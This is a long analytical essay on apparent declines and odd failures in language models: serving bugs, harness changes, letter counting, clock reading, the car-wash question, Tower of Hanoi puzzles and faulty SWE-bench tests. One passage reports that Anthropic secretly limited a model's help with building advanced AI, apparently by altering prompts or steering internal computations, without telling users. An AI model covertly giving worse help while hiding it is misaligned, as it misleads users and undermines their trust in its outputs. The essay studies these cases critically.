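Recovery after a rollback, a return to an earlier version of the software, is weak evidence of what caused a problem when several repairs come close together. Anthropic did a rollback on 2 September to fix Sonnet 4's corrupted output, and began the routing fix on 4 September. It also reversed the top-*k* change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it had been unable to reproduce that fault on the model. If Sonnet 4's users were happier by the middle of the month, we couldn't tell from that which repair was responsible. The evidence for Haiku 3.5 is stronger because engineers had observed the top-*k* fault on that model before they removed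 it.

Such a search may also find no serious fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming tool. The team tested each type of hardware separately, found slightly worse results on some older machines and removed those machines. It also found a sampling bug that made answers switch language partway through in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Neither problem explained a general decline. Quality fell each time the software summarized a long conversation to free up space, and a growing share of sessions relied on those summaries. Some of the decline therefore probably came from how people were using Codex.

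### Comparable cases in 2026

In 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu found a fault that appeared only when its servers were busy. Users of its GLM-5 model reported garbled and repetitive answers in long programming jobs, but Zhipu's engineers saw nothing wrong in standard runs, according to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's account. They reproduced the problem by imitating the live service and increasing the load. A server stores intermediate results from the text it has already read so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Under heavy load, Zhipu's software sometimes reused part of that memory before an earlier write to it had finished, so the model could work from the wrong data. A reference deployment therefore has to be tested under realistic load as well as in ideal conditions.

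Anthropic had trouble again that spring, this time in a harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes three changes that made Claude Code worse:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a feature meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion happened again at every later turn, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
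- On 16 April it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. A later test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Customers who called the models directly, without Claude Code, weren't affected, so direct access served as the reference deployment. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the models "were not to blame". Only the repeated deletion was a malfunction in the ordinary sense. The lower reasoning setting worked as Anthropic intended, but the company had misjudged what users wanted. The word limits also worked as written, but they had an unintended effect on coding. Users complained in all three cases that Claude Code had become worse, and Anthropic's tests again failed to reproduce the problems at first.

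Outsiders have since set up their own references. TechTrenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes LiveNerf, a tracker that puts the same 78 hard questions to Claude Opus 5.5 every day through Claude Code, along with a control model. LiveNerf had found no change up to 23 October 2026, the day before a widely read complaint that the model had become "dumber". With so few questions, chance can typically move one day's score by up to 5.7 points, so a drop of 3% would take many days to show. The tracker also fixes the amount of reasoning, so it would have missed the change of 4 March.

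A deliberate restriction can produce the same evidence as a fault. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly limited the model's help with building advanced language models. The possible methods included altering users' prompts and steering the model's internal computations, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic, and it withdrew them on 10 June, two days after they began. A researcher comparing the public service with an unrestricted copy of the model would have seen the public answers get worse on a known date and improve after the reversal. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Edwin Arbus, who handles community relations at the company, called the failure to tell users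 a mistake. Anthropic now shows a message when it blocks such a request, so users can tell the restriction from a fault.

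## Easy tasks that strong models fail

Unlike Anthropic's serving faults, some failures appear in every deployment of a model. Three became famous because nearly everyone can do the tasks: counting the r's in "strawberry", reading an analog clock, and deciding whether to walk or drive to a car wash. People often cite these failures as proof that language models lack some basic competence. The evidence for a lack of competence is good for clocks, poor for letter counting and mixed for the car wash.

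### Counting letters

In 2024 most language models answered "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 15.25% of 7,790 words.

The usual explanation is tokenization. OpenAI's software splits "strawberry" into pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry". (The paper prints the middle piece as "raw", which would give the word a fourth r.) The network receives a number for each piece and no letters. To count correctly, it must have learned from its training text that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two. Someone who sees the numeral 17 and has to say how many e's are in its name faces a similar problem, because she must recall the spelling before she can count. (There are four.)

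Spelling the word out helps, as we would expect if tokens are the obstacle. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly when the user first asked for a list of its letters and then asked how many r's were on the list. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons in writing before it answers, was correct without this help but took about 22 seconds. A request to list the letters doesn't contain the answer, so by Harding and Sharadin's standard it elicits an ability the model already has.

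But listing the letters gives the network more steps before it has to answer, as well as one token per letter. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) describes an experiment that changed only the tokens, by feeding in the word as single letters. The models still miscounted, and the paper rejects the token explanation. It also considers another possible cause, that developers train models on whole words and seldom on tasks that require analysing them letter by letter.

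*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues instead that a model that doesn't know how many r's are in the token "str" will fail however well it counts. *StringLLM* (2024) offers some support, since models did worse on strings of ordinary words, which tokenizers tend to keep whole, than on random strings, which they break into smaller pieces. Random strings differ from words in other ways too, so this is only suggestive.

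The forced-letter experiment doesn't settle whether tokens cause the miscounting either. A model trained on ordinary tokens has rarely seen words split into single letters, so the change removes one obstacle and may add another. A cleaner test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary tokens and one on single letters, and make both answer immediately. If the single-letter model miscounted just as often, tokens wouldn't be the cause. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) concluded that researchers still didn't understand the errors.

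GPT-4o could spell "strawberry" and could count letters once they were listed, but it didn't do both unless someone prompted it. It had the competence and failed to use it, and the input format made that failure more likely. If it had also misspelled the words it miscounted, it would have lacked the knowledge. These error rates are from 2024 models, and Mollick's remark in 2026 that letter counting had become trivial fits what o1-preview could already do. "Strawberry" is no longer much use as a test because a model can learn the answer from articles about it, so "strawberrry", with an extra r, would be better.

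### Reading clocks

ClockBench, which Alek Safar created in 2025, is a set of 720 questions about 180 drawings of clocks. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* lists four kinds of question. A model has to say whether the clock shows a valid time and, if so, what it is. It also has to add or subtract time, turn one hand by a given angle, and convert a New York time to another time zone. When the test came out, five people scored 89.1% and the best of 11 models scored 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*.

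Stanford HAI reports that by March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.4, read analog clocks correctly about 50% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.9%. People who misread a clock were typically off by three minutes, but the models' median errors ranged from about one hour to three. A small slip can cause a one-hour error. At 2:58 the hour hand is one degree short of the 3, and a reader who thinks it is on the 3 will answer 3:58. A three-hour error requires a bigger mistake, such as confusing the two hands.

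More reasoning doesn't seem to help models read clocks, which is the main difference from letter counting. On ClockBench's leaderboard, the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% and the version that reasons at length scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, against 11.1% for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. The versions may differ in other ways, so these scores don't prove that reasoning does harm, but they fit the usual explanation that the models get too little detail from the image to locate the hands, and written reasoning can't recover that detail.

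Several experiments have tried to find out which visual details models miss when they read clocks. The University of Edinburgh's *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars* reports that models did no better when researchers removed the second hand. The team suspects that models have trouble finding the hands and judging their angles. In *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, the blogger synthsentience found that Claude models read a dial almost perfectly when the pointer's tip reached the labels, but very badly when it stopped short, as an hour hand usually does. This was an informal test on one company's models, but it points to a specific difficulty with extending a line to see which number it would hit.

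A gap in the training data could also explain the errors. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, suspected that models see too few pictures of clocks at different times. (Advertisements usually show watches at about ten past ten.) They tested this by giving GPT-4.1 extra training. According to Stanford HAI, training on 5,000 artificial clock images improved its readings of familiar styles, but not of photographs or of clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also got worse at judging which way they pointed. Stanford HAI concludes that the difficulty lies less in the training data than in combining several visual cues. That may be right, but 5,000 images in a few styles are still narrow training data. Training on hundreds of styles and testing on new ones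 would be a fairer test.

So clock reading looks like a gap in competence, at least up to GPT-5.4. The best reason for doubt comes from *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), which tested whether models could tell which way each symbol pointed on eye charts of 61 symbols. In their fast modes, GPT got 97.0% right and Gemini 43.0%. Claude, when the researchers called it directly, got 98.6% with a full prompt and 50.1% with a shortened one, so nearly all its errors with the shortened prompt came from the instructions rather than its vision. If a better prompt or a larger image brought GPT-5.4 close to human accuracy on the same clocks, its low score would be a failure of elicitation or a mismatch with the input format. Researchers could also give the model the angles of the hands as numbers. If it then told the time correctly, the gap would be in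 its vision rather than its knowledge of clocks.

The March leaderboard doesn't include GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used both, along with a specialized clock reader, to judge whether computer-generated clocks were legible. The researchers evidently thought the two models could read clocks well enough to be useful, but that choice doesn't show how well the models read them.

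### Adding and counting for economists

Behavioural economists often measure effort by paying people to do dull tasks. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks, as screenshots, to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 20 times each.

| Task | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Find the two numbers in a grid that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
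| Decode digits into letters with a key | 94.1% |
| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Copy out distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copy out a string of symbols and spaces | 37.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table of 150 zeros and ones | 27.2% |
| Solve a small Sudoku | 25.0% |

The models could read digits from an image, since the sums were pictures too. But counting zeros leaves far more room for error. A model that judged each cell correctly 99% of the time would get all 150 right only about 22% of the time, and Belotti and colleagues gave no credit for near misses. They also marked an answer wrong if it ran past 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, which may have lowered the Sudoku scores in particular.

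Belotti and colleagues attribute the bad counting to limits in how the networks are built. Those limits can't apply to all language models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro counted correctly in 85% of its attempts. Giving the weaker models the same table as text would show whether they have trouble counting or seeing. If the errors went away, the task would be a poor match for image input. If the errors persisted even with a higher token limit, these models would lack the competence to count that far.

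An economist can offer people more money to distinguish those who can't do a task from those who don't bother. Belotti and colleagues promised the models payment for correct answers, but the promise made no detectable difference.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media in which a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the company Opper AI then tested 53 models and found only five that answered correctly every time.

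The proposed explanation is that a familiar pattern overrides the detail that matters. Most people who ask whether to walk or drive 50 metres should walk, but someone going to wash their car needs to take it. Li and colleagues tested this explanation on seven models with public weights. They varied the distance to a car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred "walk" to "drive". They did the same for a coffee shop. A model that fully accounted for the need for the car would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, all seven models' preference for walking started lower than it did for the coffee shop but fell with distance in much the same way. Six models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

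The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was right only because it hardly favoured walking to begin with. Even for a coffee 10 metres away, its score was 0.9, where the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "walk" to that of "drive", and zero means no preference. Mentioning the car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5, which leaves roughly −1.6, so "drive" was about five times as probable as "walk". The need for the car affected every model's answer, but only as one consideration to weigh against the distance.

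A correct answer does not always show that a model is competent. A model that always recommends driving will pass the car wash test, but it will also recommend driving to someone who only wants to buy a gift card there. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ in one such fact, such as whether the user has to move a couch or a lamp, and used them to test ten models in July 2026.

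| | Took account of the condition when it applied | Acted as if it applied when it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

The ten models answered an average of 73% of the car wash type of question correctly, where something has to be at the destination, and GPT-5.4 only 47%. The human scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose questions on which people agreed.

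In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but the wording suppresses it. They wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and surrounded the impossible part with numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. When the researchers asked four models about the underlying fact directly, more than 90% of the answers they rechecked became correct.

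Wu and colleagues rechecked only answers in which the model had noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway. These made up 13.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers. They didn't recheck the further 41.1% that counted as outright failures. Their result is therefore good evidence about models that notice a problem and ignore it, but only weak evidence about models that miss it. They also built the test from requests that had fooled a strong model, so the scores don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

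Prompts can make a large difference. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times with each prompt. Given only the question, the model never recommended driving. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised that to 30%, and an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85%. In a follow-up on Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instruction led the model to recommend driving 100 times out of 100, and every answer mentioned that the car had to be there. When the instruction was inside a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products, it worked 0% to 30% of the time.

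Both studies used only the version of the question in which driving is correct. Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models, and the model clearly got better at telling the paired questions apart in only one of the twelve combinations, by a small amount. An instruction can make a model more cautious about everything without making it better at noticing what matters.

For Sonnet 4.6, the car wash looks like a failure to use a competence, since the model could state the relevant fact and act on it under the right conditions. The input format doesn't explain the failure, because the question is plain text and contains everything needed to answer it. If Sonnet 4.6 with the same instruction also recommended driving to buy a gift card, the diagnosis would change, because the model would have acquired a habit of recommending cars rather than the ability to tell when one is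 needed. GPT-5.4's 47% on questions of this type is harder to classify, because the model shows some ability but very little reliability.

### Why training leaves gaps

One general explanation of unevenness is that training with automatic rewards favours mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that progress is fastest where training data and measurements are plentiful. They sorted the benchmarks that accompanied Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 by the abilities they test, and found that some, such as monitoring one's own work, were badly underrepresented. As an example, they asked leading models for a web page for practising one-move checkmates. The models wrote competent code for the board but often set up illegal positions, and didn't check them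 with the chess software they had already loaded.

This is a correlation, and companies may also prefer to publish tests on which their models do well. Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation either. Reading a clock and counting the r's in a word were always easy to check, since a program can draw clocks set to known times and count letters with one line of code. But developers had little commercial reason to train models on these tasks. Models' abilities probably depend more on which tasks developers choose to reward than on which ones they could reward.

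Performance also depends on what people happen to write about and photograph. One suspected gap is a shortage of pictures of clocks showing different times. Adding examples may fix one gap but leave others. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks the underlying problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Thomas McCoy and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2023: training on text prediction biases a model's answers towards probable text, even when the correct answer is improbable. This fits the car wash question, since "walk" is the usual advice for a short distance. If the explanation is right, models should also tend to misread clocks as showing common times, such as ten past ten. Anyone with the models' wrong answers could check this.

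None of this shows what happens inside a network, and large models are hard to study because nobody knows exactly which intermediate steps they need. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, a single-author preprint of October 2026, avoids this problem by using a small artificial game. Each turn has a board with weights in five slots. The next board depends on whether the total in the first slot is low, medium or high, and on whether the last total that wasn't medium was low or high. The other four slots are irrelevant.

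The networks learned to predict very well on average, but their probabilities were off by as much as 0.25 on some specially constructed sequences. A simple classifier could read the first slot's total from a network's internal state 97% to 98% of the time, but the other totals only 5% to 10% of the time. The networks had learned the part of the arithmetic that the predictions required, and even that part was unreliable near the boundaries between low, medium and high.

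The networks' accuracy also depended on the form of their input. When they received exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value, they misclassified at most two of the 24,435 possible boards. When they received the same totals as fractions, they misclassified between 10 and 317. This gives some support to the token explanation of letter counting, because an input can contain everything a network needs in a form that is harder to learn from, though some mistakes remained even with exact totals. Further training could also introduce errors. A single update aimed at better predictions was enough to do so in a part of the network that had been adding perfectly. The networks were tiny, so whether large language models become uneven in the same way is still untested.

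## Whether the Tower of Hanoi failures were failures of reasoning

When a model fails a task made up of hundreds of easy steps, it may have been unable to work out the steps, or it may have slipped while carrying them out. Researchers have argued over this distinction since *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), reported that the reasoning models of the day scored zero on simple puzzles once the puzzles passed a certain size. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), took this as further evidence that such models can't reliably reason beyond what their training covered, while Willison thought they had run out of output tokens.

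### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The solver must move all the other discs out of the way before moving the largest, then move them all back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *N* discs take at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs.

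The other three puzzles grow more slowly. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) sets out the lengths of the shortest solutions.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* discs to another peg | 2^*N* − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers on a line with one empty cell, by sliding or jumping forward | (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves |
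| River Crossing | Ferry *N* actors and their *N* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Depends on *N* and on the boat |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *N* blocks by moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to *N* |

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer, with versions that answer directly. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move and accepted any legal route to the goal, but a single illegal move failed the attempt.

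On the smallest puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and every model scored zero at large sizes. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. As the puzzles grew, they wrote more reasoning at first, then less near the size at which they stopped succeeding, although most had plenty of tokens left. This drop was largest in o3-mini. When the researchers put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, accuracy still fell at about the same size. They concluded that these models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities and might be facing "fundamental barriers".

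### Whether the answers would fit

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Alex Lawsen (2025), who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that a full list of moves could exceed the output limit, that some of the river crossings had no solution, and that models could write a program to solve the puzzle they had supposedly failed (also reported in 9to5Mac, 2025).

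The first version of that argument contained a serious mistake. Lawsen had assumed that a model rewrites its complete list of moves at every step, which would make the number of tokens grow with the square of the number of moves. A 64,000-token limit would then stop a model at six or seven discs, very close to where the models did fail. Readers pointed out that models write the list only once for large puzzles, and he corrected the calculation. He had also stated five tokens per move while his formulas used ten. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying he intended the reply as "obvious satire".

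At ten tokens per move, a complete list of moves for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Twelve discs take 40,950, which leaves some room for reasoning, and thirteen take 81,910, which exceeds the limit. Apple's group has since removed all results above twelve discs. The limit can't explain the failures below twelve discs. Even 25 complete lists for eight discs would have fitted, which matters because Apple's prompt told models to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution.

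Lawsen answered that the models stop early by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Graders should distinguish such unfinished lists from wrong ones. But a list that only stops early contains no illegal move, and Apple's simulator usually found a wrong move, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 for eight discs and around move 100 of the 1,023 for ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports a Tower of Hanoi test in which no answer reached the 30,000-token limit.

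### Small slips over many moves

A model might use the correct method and still make an occasional error. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, regardless of earlier moves, its chance of getting all *n* moves right is *pⁿ*.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Faultless if *p* = 0.999 | Faultless if *p* = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% | 28% |
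| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% | practically 0 |

This imaginary model is the same at eight discs as at twelve, yet its score falls from good to almost zero. Each extra disc squares the chance of success and then multiplies it by *p*, so the score seems to collapse when plotted against the number of discs.

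A slip rate of one in a thousand moves is too low to explain Apple's results, because it predicts 77% success at eight discs. A higher constant rate fits DeepSeek-R1's results quite well. R1 solved eight discs 18.2% of the time and never solved nine. A slip rate of 0.67% per move would give 18.2% at eight discs and about 3% at nine, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts. (The number of attempts at eight discs must have differed from 25, because 18.2% of 25 isn't a whole number.)

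A constant slip rate per move fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet less well. Its accuracy was nearly perfect at five discs and close to zero at eight. If its accuracy at five discs was 95%, a constant slip rate predicts 66% at eight, so Claude must have slipped more often as the puzzle grew or the solution went on.

Apple's researchers thought it inconsistent that models sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve discs but got past move 100 with ten. Individual runs would differ that much by chance. If a model has a 1% chance of error on each move, its first error comes by move 50 in 39% of runs and after move 100 in 37%. But a similar difference between averages over many runs would be hard to reconcile with a constant error rate.

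Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 at temperature zero. It still failed at eight discs, and they concluded that sampling wasn't the cause. The result rules out bad luck in picking tokens, but a slip in the network's calculation can also give the wrong token the highest probability.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that slips of this second kind build up. To produce a token, a network weighs the earlier tokens by how relevant they are, a process called attention. Small errors in the weighting add up as the text gets longer, and the output goes wrong once the total passes a threshold. They agree that a constant, independent slip rate fits poorly. Their own formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: *r*, a measure of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

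accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. If we choose *r* to give 95% at 31 moves, the formula gives about 4% at 255 moves, much closer to Claude's results than 66%.

Researchers tested the effect of length on R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models by asking for only the first *c* moves of a ten-disc puzzle. They scrambled the discs' labels so that a memorized solution would be useless, and told the models how to choose each disc. The position of the last 1 in the move's number, written in binary, determines which disc moves. Move 12 is 1100, whose last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy fell as *c* grew, although the number of discs stayed at ten and the rule left almost nothing to plan. Length alone can therefore produce the collapse. The experiment is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because a formula with two adjustable numbers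 can fit many smooth declines. The formula also failed completely to fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition until the researchers told the model which method to use.

### River crossings with and without a solution

Lawsen was right that Apple's river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people have no solution. A model would have scored zero even for correctly answering that they were unsolvable. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a boat for four or more people can take any number of pairs across, while a smaller boat for *k* people can take at most 2*k* − 1 pairs.

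Apple's revised paper omits the impossible puzzles, explaining only that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs. It adds that the models were already failing at three pairs, which take 11 crossings. This is a good answer because neither the output limit nor a low slip rate can explain such an early failure. The paper also prints part of Claude's reasoning about two pairs. Claude rejected a legal crossing because it overlooked that an actor's own agent was still on the same bank. It then accepted a crossing that left an actor with a rival's agent, and declared the solution correct. This is one selected example, but it shows a mistake in applying the rule.

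Not all reasoning models of 2025 had this limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and it had little trouble with three pairs. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle has a simple solution in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across one pair at a time. This keeps everyone with their own agent and takes 197 crossings. Gemini's success shows that it could repeat a simple routine for a long time, but it is little evidence about its ability to search for a solution.

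Gemini's success rate was lowest with five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle that has very few valid solutions. The shortest takes only 11 crossings. Gemini used more tokens on this puzzle than on any other crossing puzzle, so it wasn't cutting its answers short. This suggests that it has real difficulty searching for a solution when few moves are safe.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

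Lawsen asked four models for a Lua program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials to give a precise figure. The models could evidently produce the method, but the program is a standard textbook exercise that they may have memorised. A harder test would change the rules so that the usual program no longer works. For example, if discs may move only between neighbouring pegs, the shortest solution for *N* discs takes 3^*N* − 1 moves and needs a different procedure.

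Apple's group replied that letting a model run a program would reveal nothing about its reasoning, much as a mathematics teacher learns little from a student who does an integral with software. This is reasonable if the exam tests calculation by hand. But a student who can explain the method and write the software has shown that she understands integration, so if she then makes a mistake on line 80 of a hand calculation, the teacher should record it as a problem with accuracy.

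The finding about supplied algorithms is less general than it first appears. For the Tower of Hanoi, Apple's prompt contained the proper recursive procedure, and a model only had to follow it. For Checker Jumping, the "algorithm" was a search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends. A model that followed it faithfully would have had to work through many failed attempts, so its failure doesn't show that it couldn't follow a solution. (Another of the study's examples has a similar weakness. Claude solved a two-disc puzzle at once and then rechecked its answer six times, which Apple's group calls overthinking. But several of those checks concerned a goal description that seemed to be missing a disc.)

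If models know the method and only lose accuracy over long stretches, splitting up the work should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and gave it the resulting position before each new request. It still failed on puzzles with about eight or more discs. They infer that it failed because the structure of the puzzle is too hard, not because the answer is too long. But one wrong move in any of the short answers still spoiled the attempt, so their method avoids the output limit but still lets slips accumulate. They also found that Gemini used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too big for it to solve. Each request asked for only a few moves, so a tendency to avoid long lists can't easily explain that drop.

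Correcting slips as they happen makes a much bigger difference. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a faultless solution for 20 discs, or 1,048,575 moves. The system made a separate request for each move, discarded suspicious answers and put the rest to a vote. Even a 50% chance of a perfect run that long requires an error rate below about 0.7 per million accepted moves. The success belongs to both the model and its harness, because people had already divided the job into single moves, and the software counted the votes and passed each result to the next request. But the model wrote each move and the resulting position, so the run would have been impossible if it couldn't usually get both right.

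### Hard steps in Checker Jumping

Voting doesn't work on every puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 an optimal strategy and asked for one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve discs, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move. On Checker Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but a few were wrong more than half the time. If all the wrong answers agree, a majority vote of five reduces an error rate of 8% to about 0.5%, but raises an error rate of 60% to 68%.

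In most of these mistakes, the models chose a correct move but then miscopied the board, leaving out or adding a checker in a long row of identical letters. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, but haven't tested it. If numbering removed the errors, the notation would have been an auxiliary demand in Millière and Rathkopf's sense.

Whether a model got a hard step right also depended on where it started. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started from that position, and every time when it started two moves earlier and wrote out eight moves in a row. Pushkin and Abbé used this effect in a method that combines overlapping forecasts, which raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers of each colour from zero with ordinary voting to 76%. GPT-5.2 had the ability to make that move by Harding and Sharadin's standard, which is reliable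 success under some conditions.

### What would count as a limit of reasoning

Output length is an auxiliary demand in a test of planning, because a model can plan without writing out a thousand moves. But it is part of the task if the job is to carry out a thousand steps without supervision, as a program that updates bank records must. Apple's group used "reasoning" to cover both planning and exact execution, so part of the dispute is about what that word means. The experiments show that the models of 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long procedures on their own, but not that they failed to understand the Tower of Hanoi.

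A failure would be good evidence of a reasoning limit if the puzzle had a short solution, the model had ample room to answer, and the errors persisted when the notation changed and when software kept track of the position. The number of discs should also affect accuracy separately from the number of moves. To test this, researchers could ask for 30 moves from puzzles with 5, 10 and 15 discs, starting from many different positions and with no strategy supplied. If accuracy fell as the number of discs rose, planning would be the likely obstacle. If accuracy stayed level, the original collapse would mostly have come from accumulated slips.

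The five-pair river crossing comes closest to meeting these conditions, although none of these studies tested whether Gemini would solve it if software checked each crossing against the rules. Shojaee and colleagues also report no results for people, who would surely make mistakes too if they had to write out 1,023 moves without touching a disc. The newest OpenAI model in the follow-ups is GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, so the follow-ups don't show where the strongest models of late 2026 would fail.

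## Benchmarks with faulty tests and different harnesses

A model that is given an unsolvable river-crossing puzzle scores zero whatever it writes. Programming benchmarks can produce the same result less obviously, when the model solves a task but the marking program records a failure.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Developers soon reported their scores on it whenever they released a model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that led the company to stop using the benchmark.

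### How a correct solution fails

Each problem comes from the history of an open-source Python program. Someone reported a bug or asked for a feature, and a programmer changed the code. The model gets the report and the code from before the change, and has to write its own fix. The fix must pass every test in two sets, which the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the other checks that nothing else has broken.

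The original programmers wrote these tests to check their own change, and someone else may solve the same problem differently. For example, a user of pylint, a tool for checking Python code, complained that its diagrams ignored type hints, the notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the complaint doesn't mention. A model that repairs the diagrams correctly but gives its function another name fails before any test of the diagrams can run.

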